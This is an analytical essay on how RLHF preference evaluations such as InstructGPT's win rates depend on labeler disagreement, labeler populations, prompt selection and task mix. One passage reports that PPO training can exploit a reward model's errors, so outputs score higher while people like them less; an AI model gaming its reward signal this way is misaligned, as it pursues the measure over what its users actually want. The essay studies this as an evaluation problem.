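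Standard training methods discard information about how much labelers disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a reward model's scores for two outputs could separate contested pairs from agreed ones, and the usual kinds of reward model did slightly worse than chance. A language model acting as judge did no better, naming a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. InstructGPT's win rates also fail to reflect disagreement, because a comparison with one label counts as a full win even if half the labelers would have chosen the other output.

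Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement comes from the texts. If some pairs are inherently ambiguous, people should disagree about those pairs however the question is asked. They recruited 33 graduate students and chose 720 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two students judged each pair in two ways, by scoring each response separately from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two responses. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

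In direct comparisons, two students gave the same verdict (one response, the other, or neither) 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. When students scored the responses separately, their agreement was similar, but they disagreed about different pairs. The correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and the overlap between the most disputed items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few texts are ambiguous in every format, and that the task and the choice of annotators matter more.

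Two judgements per pair are too few to establish this firmly. If a pair divides people evenly, two students would agree half the time by chance, so an ambiguous pair could easily look clear in one format and disputed in the other. Chance may therefore partly explain the low correlation.

In the experiment, a student's verdict also often changed with the rating format. Students' direct choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, which is about how often different people agreed with each other.

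### Whether people agree with themselves

Having labelers judge the same pair twice would help separate random error from stable differences. On a given pair, let p_A and p_B be the chances that labelers A and B choose the first output each time they see it. If every choice is independent,

disagreement between A and B = their average disagreement with themselves + (p_A − p_B)²

For example, if A chooses the first output 90% of the time and B chooses it 60% of the time, A will contradict an earlier choice 18% of the time and B 48% of the time, an average of 33%. They will disagree with each other 42% of the time. The 9 percentage points of disagreement above that 33% average come from the stable difference between them.

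InstructGPT's training labelers disagreed with each other on 27.4% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report no repeat judgements, so it is unknown how much of this disagreement came from stable differences between labelers and how much from labelers being inconsistent themselves. If labelers contradicted their own earlier judgements on 20% of comparisons, for example, stable differences would account for the remaining 7.4 points, but if they did so on 27.4%, stable differences would account for none of the disagreement.

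*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a small-sample estimate of how often people repeat their own judgments, though on a different task. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 (68%).

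Stronger preferences seemed more stable. People repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent for testing their models and used only the strong ones.

People changed their answers in 32% of 75 comparisons, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way, while InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other on 27.4% of pairs. If OpenAI's labelers were as inconsistent as these participants, random inconsistency alone could explain all the disagreement in OpenAI's data. But OpenAI's labelers were probably more consistent, because they had detailed rules, while the participants simply chose the answer they would like to receive. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of their changes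 may not have been reversals. With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

### Answers without a settled preference

People may also contradict themselves because they had no preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in PRISM, where people rated model responses from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful prompts were on the same scale. It counts one person's ratings of the same or similar text as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of the repeated ratings in PRISM were inconsistent.

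In 44 of the PRISM cases where ratings changed by at least 15 points, the prompt, response and model were all identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from someone with no real opinion. One person saw a model respond to "Hello" with an ordinary greeting and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the researchers thought people had formed a preference on the spot. Someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These counts leave out ratings that changed by less than 15 points, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

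PluriHarms compared ratings of different prompts with similar meanings. On pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency instead of averaging out.

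The bias may come partly from the scale. A rater who gives almost every prompt 100 will look both perfectly consistent and very strict. Removing inconsistent raters would then leave a larger share of people like this, whether or not their judgement is better. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to the truth.

An answer with no preference behind it acts like a coin toss if the person has no systematic habit. Let s be the share of such answers and p the win rate among the others:

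observed win rate = (1 − s)p + s/2

If 20% of labelers' answers were random, InstructGPT's observed win rate of 73.4% would understate its lead, because it would have won about 79% of the rest. But if undecided labelers tended to choose the longer output, the win rate would shift towards whichever model wrote more.

Ghafouri and colleagues make an exception for clear differences in quality, and they accept that comparing two concrete outputs can be easier than answering an abstract question. Their evidence comes from separate ratings, many of them about harm, rather than pairwise choices about ordinary requests. Their argument therefore gives little reason to doubt InstructGPT's win over GPT-3. It is more relevant to the small difference between PPO and PPO-ptx, where labelers may often have had no real preference.

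### Why high agreement would not prove validity

Even perfect agreement would only show that labelers applied the same standard, which could be the wrong one. If every labeler always chose the longer output, they would agree on every pair and kappa would be 1, but the win rate would measure how often InstructGPT's output was longer than the other model's. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers in their summarization work relied on shortcuts like this.

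The LEAP experiment suggested that shared guidance can also raise agreement within a team without making its judgements more accurate. Some of the 72.6% agreement may therefore come from OpenAI's common instructions, chat room and screening.

Language models can agree closely with each other even when the validity of their labels is doubtful. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived labels for their 720 pairs from several small models, using the probability each model assigned to each response. Most of the pairs of models they compared had a weighted kappa above 0.8, roughly twice the students' figure, so a researcher who chose labelers by agreement alone would have picked the models. Yet the models' labels matched the students' only moderately, and models trained to follow instructions agreed more with their own versions without that training than with people.

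Repeat judgements don't solve this problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test, even if the researchers meant something else.

InstructGPT's labelers saw the prompt but couldn't ask the customer what it meant, so they could all agree and still misjudge what the customer wanted. For example, a customer might ask for a meeting summary without mentioning that they want two sentences to paste into a text message. Every labeler might sensibly prefer a thorough summary with a list of decisions, even though the customer would have preferred the shorter one.

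## What the test with held-out labelers shows

The labelers who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so training could have taught the model their quirks as well as how to follow instructions. Suppose most of them liked answers that begin by restating the question. Training would make such openings common, and the labelers would then favor InstructGPT for them in the evaluation. As a result, the 85% win rate over GPT-3 would overstate how much other people preferred InstructGPT.

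This worry applies most to the comparison with GPT-3, which was not trained on data from these labelers. The supervised baseline was trained on their demonstrations, so it may have picked up some of the same quirks.

### A second group of labelers

To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired held-out labelers, who had no part in the training, from the same two vendors but without a screening test. The researchers used their ratings to calculate each model's win rate against the 175B supervised baseline, as they had for the training labelers.

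The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 "at about the same rate" as the training labelers, and InstructGPT models of every size beat GPT-3 by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that InstructGPT isn't simply overfitting to the training labelers' preferences. They call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

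Measuring every model against the supervised baseline could have hidden some overfitting to the training labelers' preferences. If the held-out labelers didn't like quirks that InstructGPT and the baseline shared, the win rate between those two models might not change. But GPT-3 would do better against the baseline, which would narrow the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The researchers report no large change of this kind.

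Win rates that are "about the same" in both groups could still differ modestly. If each group's win rate had a margin of ± 3 points, like the 85% figure, the difference between the groups would have a margin of about 4 points. The training labelers' quirks could therefore have added three or four points to InstructGPT's win rate without being detected in this test, but they could not plausibly explain the 35 points between 85% and a tie at 50%.

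The held-out labelers also hadn't been screened for agreement with OpenAI's researchers. Their similar preferences suggest that screening had little effect on the result, unless the effects of screening and of supplying training data cancelled each other out.

### Predicting an unseen labeler's choices

In a second test, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, which would be about eight people each. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out a different group each time. They repeated this with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy.

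The gap is 2.8 points, with a margin of about 1 point if the two errors are independent. It can't come from a difference in the amount of training data, because the same reward models produced both figures. Guessing would score 50%, so about seven eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new people. The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which means that a reward model predicted an unfamiliar labeler's choices almost as well as a colleague's own choices would have. (The two figures may come from different comparisons.)

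The gap may exaggerate the role of personal taste. The paper doesn't specify whether the 72.4% comes from comparisons the reward models had trained on or from new ones by the same labelers. If it comes from comparisons used in training, some of the gap reflects memorized answers.

But an average can hide a large difference on a few prompts. If the whole gap came from one comparison in ten, accuracy on those comparisons would be 28 points lower for new labelers, so a starting accuracy of 72% would drop to 44%, which is worse than guessing. This could happen if most requests were uncontroversial but labelers had opposite tastes in, say, poetry.

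Cross-validation also can't detect a preference that all the labelers share, such as one for longer outputs. A reward model could learn this preference from any four groups and use it to predict the fifth, so both accuracy figures would rise and the gap would stay small. Shared preferences are plausible because the labelers went through the same screening and received the same guidance.

Accuracy on ordinary outputs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model is a safe target for PPO, which can exploit its errors. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported this in models trained on human feedback. As reward scores increased, people's preference for the outputs first rose and then fell. The held-out labelers judged outputs from the final InstructGPT model, so their ratings are better evidence about it than the cross-validation is.

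### Four kinds of generalization

A preference for InstructGPT could extend beyond the training labelers in several ways, and OpenAI's experiments tested only the narrowest.

| Who judges | What changes | Tested by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| New individuals from the same vendors | Personal taste | Yes, by both experiments |
| People with other instructions | The definition of a good output | No |
| Other populations | Culture, language, age and experience | No |
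| The users who wrote the prompts | Knowledge of what each prompt was for | No |

The held-out labelers presumably followed the same rules as the training labelers. A rule that ranks a short, accurate answer above a fuller one with a small error would make both groups more likely to choose the same answer, whatever their personal preferences. Both groups were also paid for this kind of work through Upwork or Scale AI, so they may have had more in common with each other than with the general public. Neither group knew anything about what the customer wanted beyond the text of the prompt.

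### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more

The held-out labelers agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did, by 4.7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2. This is surprising, because screening for agreement with OpenAI's researchers should have made the training labelers more alike. The published figures don't show why this happened, so the explanations below are conjecture.

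The simplest explanation for the held-out labelers' higher agreement rate is that they judged easier pairs. They took part only in evaluation, where many pairs contained a GPT-3 output that ignored the task and another output that followed it. The training labelers' rate may include the closer comparisons collected for training. If labelers agree 95% of the time on easy pairs and 65% on close ones, as in the earlier example, raising the share of easy pairs from about 25% to 41% would explain the whole difference.

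The change in instructions may also have lowered agreement among the training labelers, who had to reverse their priorities for the final evaluation. They would have disagreed more if some adapted faster than others. The held-out labelers may have learned only the final rules.

Screening itself could have lowered agreement. OpenAI wanted people who would notice subtle problems, such as an insult that only members of one group would recognize. Labelers who notice more problems have more chances to weigh them differently from one another.

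The unscreened labelers may have relied more on obvious cues, such as length or neat formatting. That would raise their agreement but make their preference for InstructGPT less informative, because they could all be rewarding its style. If they instead had easier pairs to compare, their higher agreement is no reason to doubt that preference.

### RLHF and supervised training with other raters

Dubois and colleagues also compared RLHF with supervised training, without OpenAI's labelers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared pairs of its outputs on another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to run PPO. To evaluate the supervised and RLHF models, crowdworkers chose between each model's output and one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

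| Model | Human win rate over text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 6.5 ± 0.9% |
| text-davinci-001, an earlier OpenAI model | 32.5 ± 1.6% |
| Supervised, then further tuned on preferred outputs | 37.9 ± 1.7% |
| Supervised, 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7 ± 1.7% |
| Supervised, 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3 ± 1.7% |
| Best of 1,024 supervised outputs, by reward model score | 50.7 ± 1.8% |
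| PPO | 55.1 ± 1.7% |

PPO scored 10.8 points higher than the supervised model it started from. The reported margins are about one standard error for 805 judgements, so 95% intervals would be roughly twice as wide, but the difference would still be clear. Neither more demonstrations nor imitating the outputs people preferred produced the same gain. The two methods that clearly beat the original supervised model both used a reward model.

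This comparison is indirect, but under the Bradley-Terry assumption PPO would win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons with the supervised model. InstructGPT's 73.4% is higher, but the models, data and instructions were too different to conclude much from the gap.

The way the experiment chose and used its raters limits what it adds to OpenAI's held-out test. Dubois and colleagues chose 16 crowdworkers from 34 candidates by requiring more than 70% agreement with their own judgements, much as OpenAI had done. The same crowdworkers supplied both the training preferences and the final ratings. The experiment therefore repeats InstructGPT's original design with new people. It shows that RLHF can produce a model that another pool likes when that pool supplies the training preferences, but it doesn't test whether a model trained on one pool's choices pleases a different pool.

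The results for OpenAI's own models come closer to such a test. The crowdworkers, who had no part in training either model, preferred text-davinci-003 to text-davinci-001 in 67.5% of comparisons. Dubois and colleagues note that text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The two models may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of PPO.

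Length is another possible reason for these wins. The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer outputs, and training on their feedback made outputs longer. The small PPO model even had a higher win rate against text-davinci-003 than ChatGPT did, at 55.1% to 52.9%. The researchers attribute this surprising result to their instruction that ChatGPT keep its answers under 1,000 characters. OpenAI's held-out labelers could have shared the training labelers' preference for length, in which case agreement between the two groups wouldn't reveal it.

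### What wider populations prefer

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) drew on a much broader group than a small pool of contractors. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples from the United Kingdom and the United States designed to match the census. They talked to 21 models on subjects of their choice and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what counted as good. The researchers asked that some conversations cover personal values or controversial subjects, and limited the models' answers to about 50 words so that length would matter less.

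The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

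Differences in taste explain only some of these shifts. Participants rated answers to their own prompts, so a model might do badly in one region because it lacked information about the topics people there asked about. Chance also has a large effect in small samples. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were hard to rank. But they also found that people from different backgrounds sometimes preferred different answers to nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

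No model was the favorite of most people. In the US sample, the most popular model came first 45% of the time when a participant saw it with three others, compared with 25% expected by chance. It could still win most two-way comparisons. If the other three models were equally popular, a 45% share would correspond to winning about 71% of comparisons with any one of them. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the supervised baseline is likewise compatible with many people preferring a third model's answer.

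Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 from the representative samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well the choice suited the rest. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the whole population but worse for people who weren't white, so an overall average can improve while a minority gets a worse model.

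PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers and still disproportionately White, Western and educated. More recent studies have recruited far more people. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, sampled by age, ethnicity, location and politics, evaluated 28 models. Samples of this size make it easier to tell real differences between groups from noise.

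For the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four short answers to everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on public speaking. One was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers had selected the other three to express different values, for example traditional, secular and balanced.

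Preferences varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar across countries. This suggests that nationality is a poor guide to a labeler's preferences. Recruiting labelers from more countries might widen the range of preferences less than recruiting different kinds of people within each country.

The survey may overstate how much individuals differ, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time. By a rough calculation, an American's score on each of the two main value scales is therefore based on about three choices, so people with identical tastes could get quite different scores by chance. The answers were also selected to bring out differences in values, which ordinary model outputs may not do.

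The default answer received 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if people had chosen at random. An evaluation with only American judges would have overestimated its appeal in the other four countries.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers people compare in preference data often don't include the one they would like best. When they took four ordinary answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only about 15% of the time, averaged across models. Held-out labelers could have faced the same problem, because they could only choose among the outputs they were shown. Someone with very different tastes from the training labelers might still prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 while wanting an answer that neither model wrote.

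The Community Alignment dataset, which is separate from the survey, is meant to address this. Its 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons between deliberately diverse answers written by a model. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

### Clear wins and close comparisons

Differences in taste matter more when two models are close in quality, as the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model can illustrate. Suppose a new population judges the same outputs, but its tastes lower InstructGPT's score by one point relative to every opponent. That shift is large enough to turn a 50% win rate into a 27% win rate.

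| InstructGPT's opponent | Win rate with the original labelers | Win rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 68% |
| Supervised baseline | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% | 47% |
| An equally good model | 50% | 27% |

InstructGPT would still clearly beat GPT-3, but its lead over the supervised baseline would disappear and few-shot GPT-3 would narrowly overtake it. The held-out labeler results make a shift that large unlikely among contractors from the same vendors, but they are much weaker evidence about other populations.

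Even 68% is probably too low for the comparison with GPT-3, because people with different tastes can still agree that an output that ignores the request is worse. When OpenAI's researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. Few people would prefer GPT-3's response, just as the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers seldom preferred LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning.

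When both answers are competent, labelers' preferences can depend on their backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One answer hopes that faith will bring the person strength, and another reminds them that healing takes time. Both follow the instruction, but religious readers could consistently prefer the first and secular readers the second. The win rate between two models that answered in these ways would depend largely on how many religious and secular labelers the researchers had hired.

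## Which prompts were judged

A win rate is an average over prompts, so it depends on what people asked the models to do as well as on who judged the answers. The InstructGPT test set contained 3,196 prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues filtered the prompts they received before testing any models, which affected what the win rates measure.

### From the Playground to the test set

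People seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI at first had few suitable prompts to train on and asked labelers to write some. The labelers invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that people had mentioned when applying for API access. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on demonstrations for these prompts and released a test version in early 2021. Most of the later prompts were instructions that customers sent to this version through the Playground.

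Whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI displayed a notice that it could train future models on the customer's prompts. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

The researchers removed near-duplicate prompts by looking for ones that began with the same long stretch of text. If a customer designing a tool to write advertisements tried the same long instruction with 300 products, this would remove most of the 300 prompts. They also kept at most 200 prompts from any one user and put all of a user's prompts in the same split (training, validation or test), so that nobody whose prompts had trained the model also supplied test prompts.

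The researchers also dropped prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, and they average about three quarters of an English word. The published statistics include a test prompt of 1,836 tokens, so the researchers probably calculated them before applying this limit. Finally, labelers could skip prompts they received.

In the paper's main text, the cap and the split are by user, but in an appendix they are by organization. If the split was by user, one person's prompts could have ended up in the training set and a colleague's similar prompts for the same product in the test set, which would have made the test slightly easier for InstructGPT.

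Because of the duplicate filter and the cap, the test set represents the variety of customers' requests better than their volume. It drew on roughly 1,770 customers, with an average of 1.81 prompts each, so no single product could dominate it. Public voting sites, by contrast, can collect many near-identical or trivial prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena, and found 205 versions of a question about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. Voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, although the two answers often barely differed.

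### What skipping unclear prompts removes

Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. One prompt the researchers wrote to resemble real ones is just "start with where". The user might want a sentence, a list of questions or the next line of a song, and a labeler can't tell which.

Skipping such prompts probably changed the win rates little. Labelers tagged 7.9% of test prompts as having unclear intent, but the paper doesn't report how many they skipped. If they skipped 8% of the prompts they saw, and InstructGPT would have won only half the comparisons with the supervised baseline on those, including them would lower its win rate from 73.4% to about 71.5%.

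Skipping prompts mainly limits what the evaluation can show about user intent. Labelers could skip the prompts whose intent they were most likely to misjudge, which a model in use can't do, so the remaining prompts make intent look easier to judge than it is. The labeling instructions also favored outputs that ask for clarification when a request is too confusing, but labelers never ranked outputs for many of the prompts that would have tested this.

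Labelers were also supposed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. The win rates therefore cover specialized requests, such as difficult code, less well than the list of customers' uses might suggest.

### Who wrote the prompts

For most of the project, people could use the API only after OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist. The list began with OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it favored the company's own networks. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

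Playground users also differ from people using a finished product because they see the whole prompt and can rewrite it until the model does what they want. A shopper who types a complaint into a store's chatbot doesn't see the instructions the store has added and may never have heard of GPT-3. The test set included prompts for prototypes of such products, but no traffic from the products themselves.

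The early InstructGPT model may also have influenced the prompts. Customers who found that it wrote good stories may have asked for more, and those who found it useless for their work may have stopped sending prompts. The test set would then contain more of the tasks that this kind of model already did fairly well.

### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset into ten categories. The examples below are based on prompts that Ouyang and colleagues invented to resemble real ones.

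| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open questions | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Reply as a wise and loving Buddha |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
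| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed questions | 2.6% | Give the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

These shares are a rough guide to the test set, which seems to have had a somewhat different mix. Labelers classed 11.8% of test prompts as tasks that should use only information in the prompt, compared with 19.4% in the reward model's training data. Test prompts were also shorter, with a median of 49 tokens compared with 64.

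### Prompts written for GPT-3

Customers wrote the main test prompts for InstructGPT models, usually as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues thought this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because its users phrased their requests differently. For example, a GPT-3 user who wanted ideas for a baby's name might type a heading and two names, then the number 3 for the model to continue from.

The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers sent to GPT-3. They left out few-shot GPT-3 because these prompts already suited ordinary GPT-3. Both training and held-out labelers judged the outputs. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than on the original prompts.

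This is good evidence that InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 didn't depend on prompt phrasing that favored it. The paper charts these results as win rates against the supervised baseline, so it gives no second figure to compare with the 85% from the direct comparison with GPT-3. The prompts again came from OpenAI's early customers, so the check covers a different way of writing prompts but not a different group of users.

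### The comparison with FLAN and T0

In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Both models were trained on public collections of language tasks. They did worse than the supervised baseline and, on the 1–7 scale, scored about the same as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. A shortage of examples doesn't explain these results. The supervised baseline learned from only 12,725 prompts, while Ouyang and colleagues sampled about a million of T0's 96 million examples to match the size of FLAN. The FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more training on the same data would probably not have helped.

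The researchers give two explanations. The public datasets lean towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also hard for public datasets to match the variety of text that real users type.

Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that the result reflects what OpenAI's customers asked for as much as how the models were trained. Suppose the FLAN model was as good as InstructGPT on the 18% of prompts that resembled its training. InstructGPT would then have to win about 84% of comparisons on the other prompts to reach 78% overall. The two models would tie on a test made up only of classification and question answering.

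### The baseline learned from different prompts

The supervised baseline had a milder version of the same handicap, because it learned mainly from prompts written by labelers, while the test prompts came from customers.

| Training data | Labeler-written prompts | Customer prompts | Customer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for the supervised baseline | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Rankings, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
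| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

InstructGPT was therefore trained much more on the kind of prompt used in the test. Its 73.4% win rate over the baseline could reflect RLHF, the closer match between training and test prompts, the amount of data, or the length of the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues don't report an experiment that separates these, so readers can only infer how much each contributed.

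The labeler-written prompts averaged 437 tokens, compared with 115 in the test set, largely because many contained worked examples. The researchers also made several training prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of examples, so the 11,295 prompts covered fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks. The poor results of FLAN and T0 suggest that such differences between training and test prompts matter.

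The results on prompts written for GPT-3 suggest that the match between training and evaluation prompts wasn't the main cause of the 73.4% win rate. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used prompts written for InstructGPT models, so its advantage from the match should have been smaller on GPT-3 prompts. The baseline had also seen thousands of prompts with worked examples, a format GPT-3 users liked to use. If the match had produced most of the lead, the lead should have shrunk a lot, but the larger InstructGPT models did only slightly worse. The match could still have had some effect, since both sets of customers wanted many of the same things.

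The amount of data is harder to compare. The baseline was trained on one demonstration per prompt, while labelers' rankings for the reward model produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties. In the AlpacaFarm experiment of Dubois and colleagues, training on 52,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 did not improve a supervised model, but training it with PPO did. The demonstrations and preference data came from the same collection of instructions, so a better match between prompts can't easily explain the gain from PPO. This experiment is the best evidence here that RLHF itself helps, though it used a much smaller model and different labelers.

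The AlpacaFarm result doesn't rule out length as an explanation, because PPO made the outputs longer and the crowdworkers preferred longer outputs. Length could have mattered for InstructGPT as well. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens (under 30 words) on labelers' prompts and 88 tokens on customers' prompts. A model that imitates them will tend to write briefly, even when a customer wants a story. When a prompt asked for a sentence using "serendipity", the labeler's demonstration was 14 words long and InstructGPT's answer was 55.

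Labelers liked the baseline's continuations least in a separate test of toxic language, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest these may have been very short or degenerate. They don't report the length of the models' outputs in the main evaluation.

A length correction of about five points, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, would reduce 73.4% to about 68%. That might be too much, since customers often wanted a longer story or a fuller explanation.

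Better-matched demonstrations could reduce the lead further. If a supervised model trained on customers' prompts had beaten the actual baseline 60% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry assumption InstructGPT would have beaten this stronger baseline in about 65% of comparisons. The 60% is a guess, but a moderate improvement in the baseline could remove a good part of InstructGPT's lead without eliminating it.

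The 73.4% therefore probably overstates what RLHF would add to a supervised model with well-matched training data. It is a fairer measure of OpenAI's whole procedure. An advantage of the method is that the researchers could use 31,144 customer prompts for reinforcement learning without paying anyone to answer them. To isolate the effect of RLHF, they could have commissioned demonstrations for the same prompts and trained a new baseline on them.

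### How the mix of tasks changes a win rate

The same two models can have very different win rates on different sets of prompts, even if neither model nor the labelers change. If a test contains several types of task, the overall win rate is

overall win rate = sum over task types of (share of prompts × win rate on that type)

For example, suppose model A beats model B on 80% of writing prompts, 55% of questions and 30% of classification prompts.

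| Test set | Writing | Questions | Classification | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly writing | 70% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55% |
| Mostly classification | 10% | 20% | 70% | 40% |

A company would be right to choose A for writing and B for sorting emails. A published win rate of 70% for A would mislead a company that wants to sort emails, even though the rate was measured correctly.

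The ranking of InstructGPT and GPT-3 also reversed on some tasks. On DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage, 175B GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT 15.2 when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples, they scored 35.3 and 33.3. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, which penalizes long answers, so people might not have preferred GPT-3's. Even so, the results show that a lead on customers' prompts doesn't always carry over to another kind of test.

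Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use the same weighted average, but over individual prompts instead of broad types. They point out that the average doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula even if the formula holds for every prompt. This may help explain why InstructGPT's win rate over FLAN was 87% when calculated indirectly but 78% when measured directly. If InstructGPT, FLAN and the supervised baseline were all equally good on 18% of prompts, applying the formula only to the other 82% would give an overall win rate of 84%, which would remove about a third of the discrepancy.

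Changing the weights of questions can also reorder models on conventional benchmarks. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) reweighted the questions in five benchmarks to match a target ranking for helpfulness. The benchmarks put 54% of pairs of the largest models in the target order with equal weights and 78% with the new weights. The target came from a reward model rather than from people, so the result shows the effect of weighting but not what users prefer.

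### How rankings vary with the prompt

Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to predict, from a prompt alone, how 130 models would rank on it. It predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. On 41,507 new comparisons, its predictions were far more accurate than those from a single overall ranking.

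They then used the predictions to send each new prompt to the model most likely to win. If one model were best for every prompt, this method could do no better than always using that model. In January 2025, all four versions of the system scored higher on Chatbot Arena than the best single model available to them. The largest lead was 25 points, equivalent to winning about 54% of comparisons with that model, though chance may have inflated it. Rankings therefore vary with the prompt, but at the top of the leaderboard, choosing a model for each prompt had a modest average benefit.

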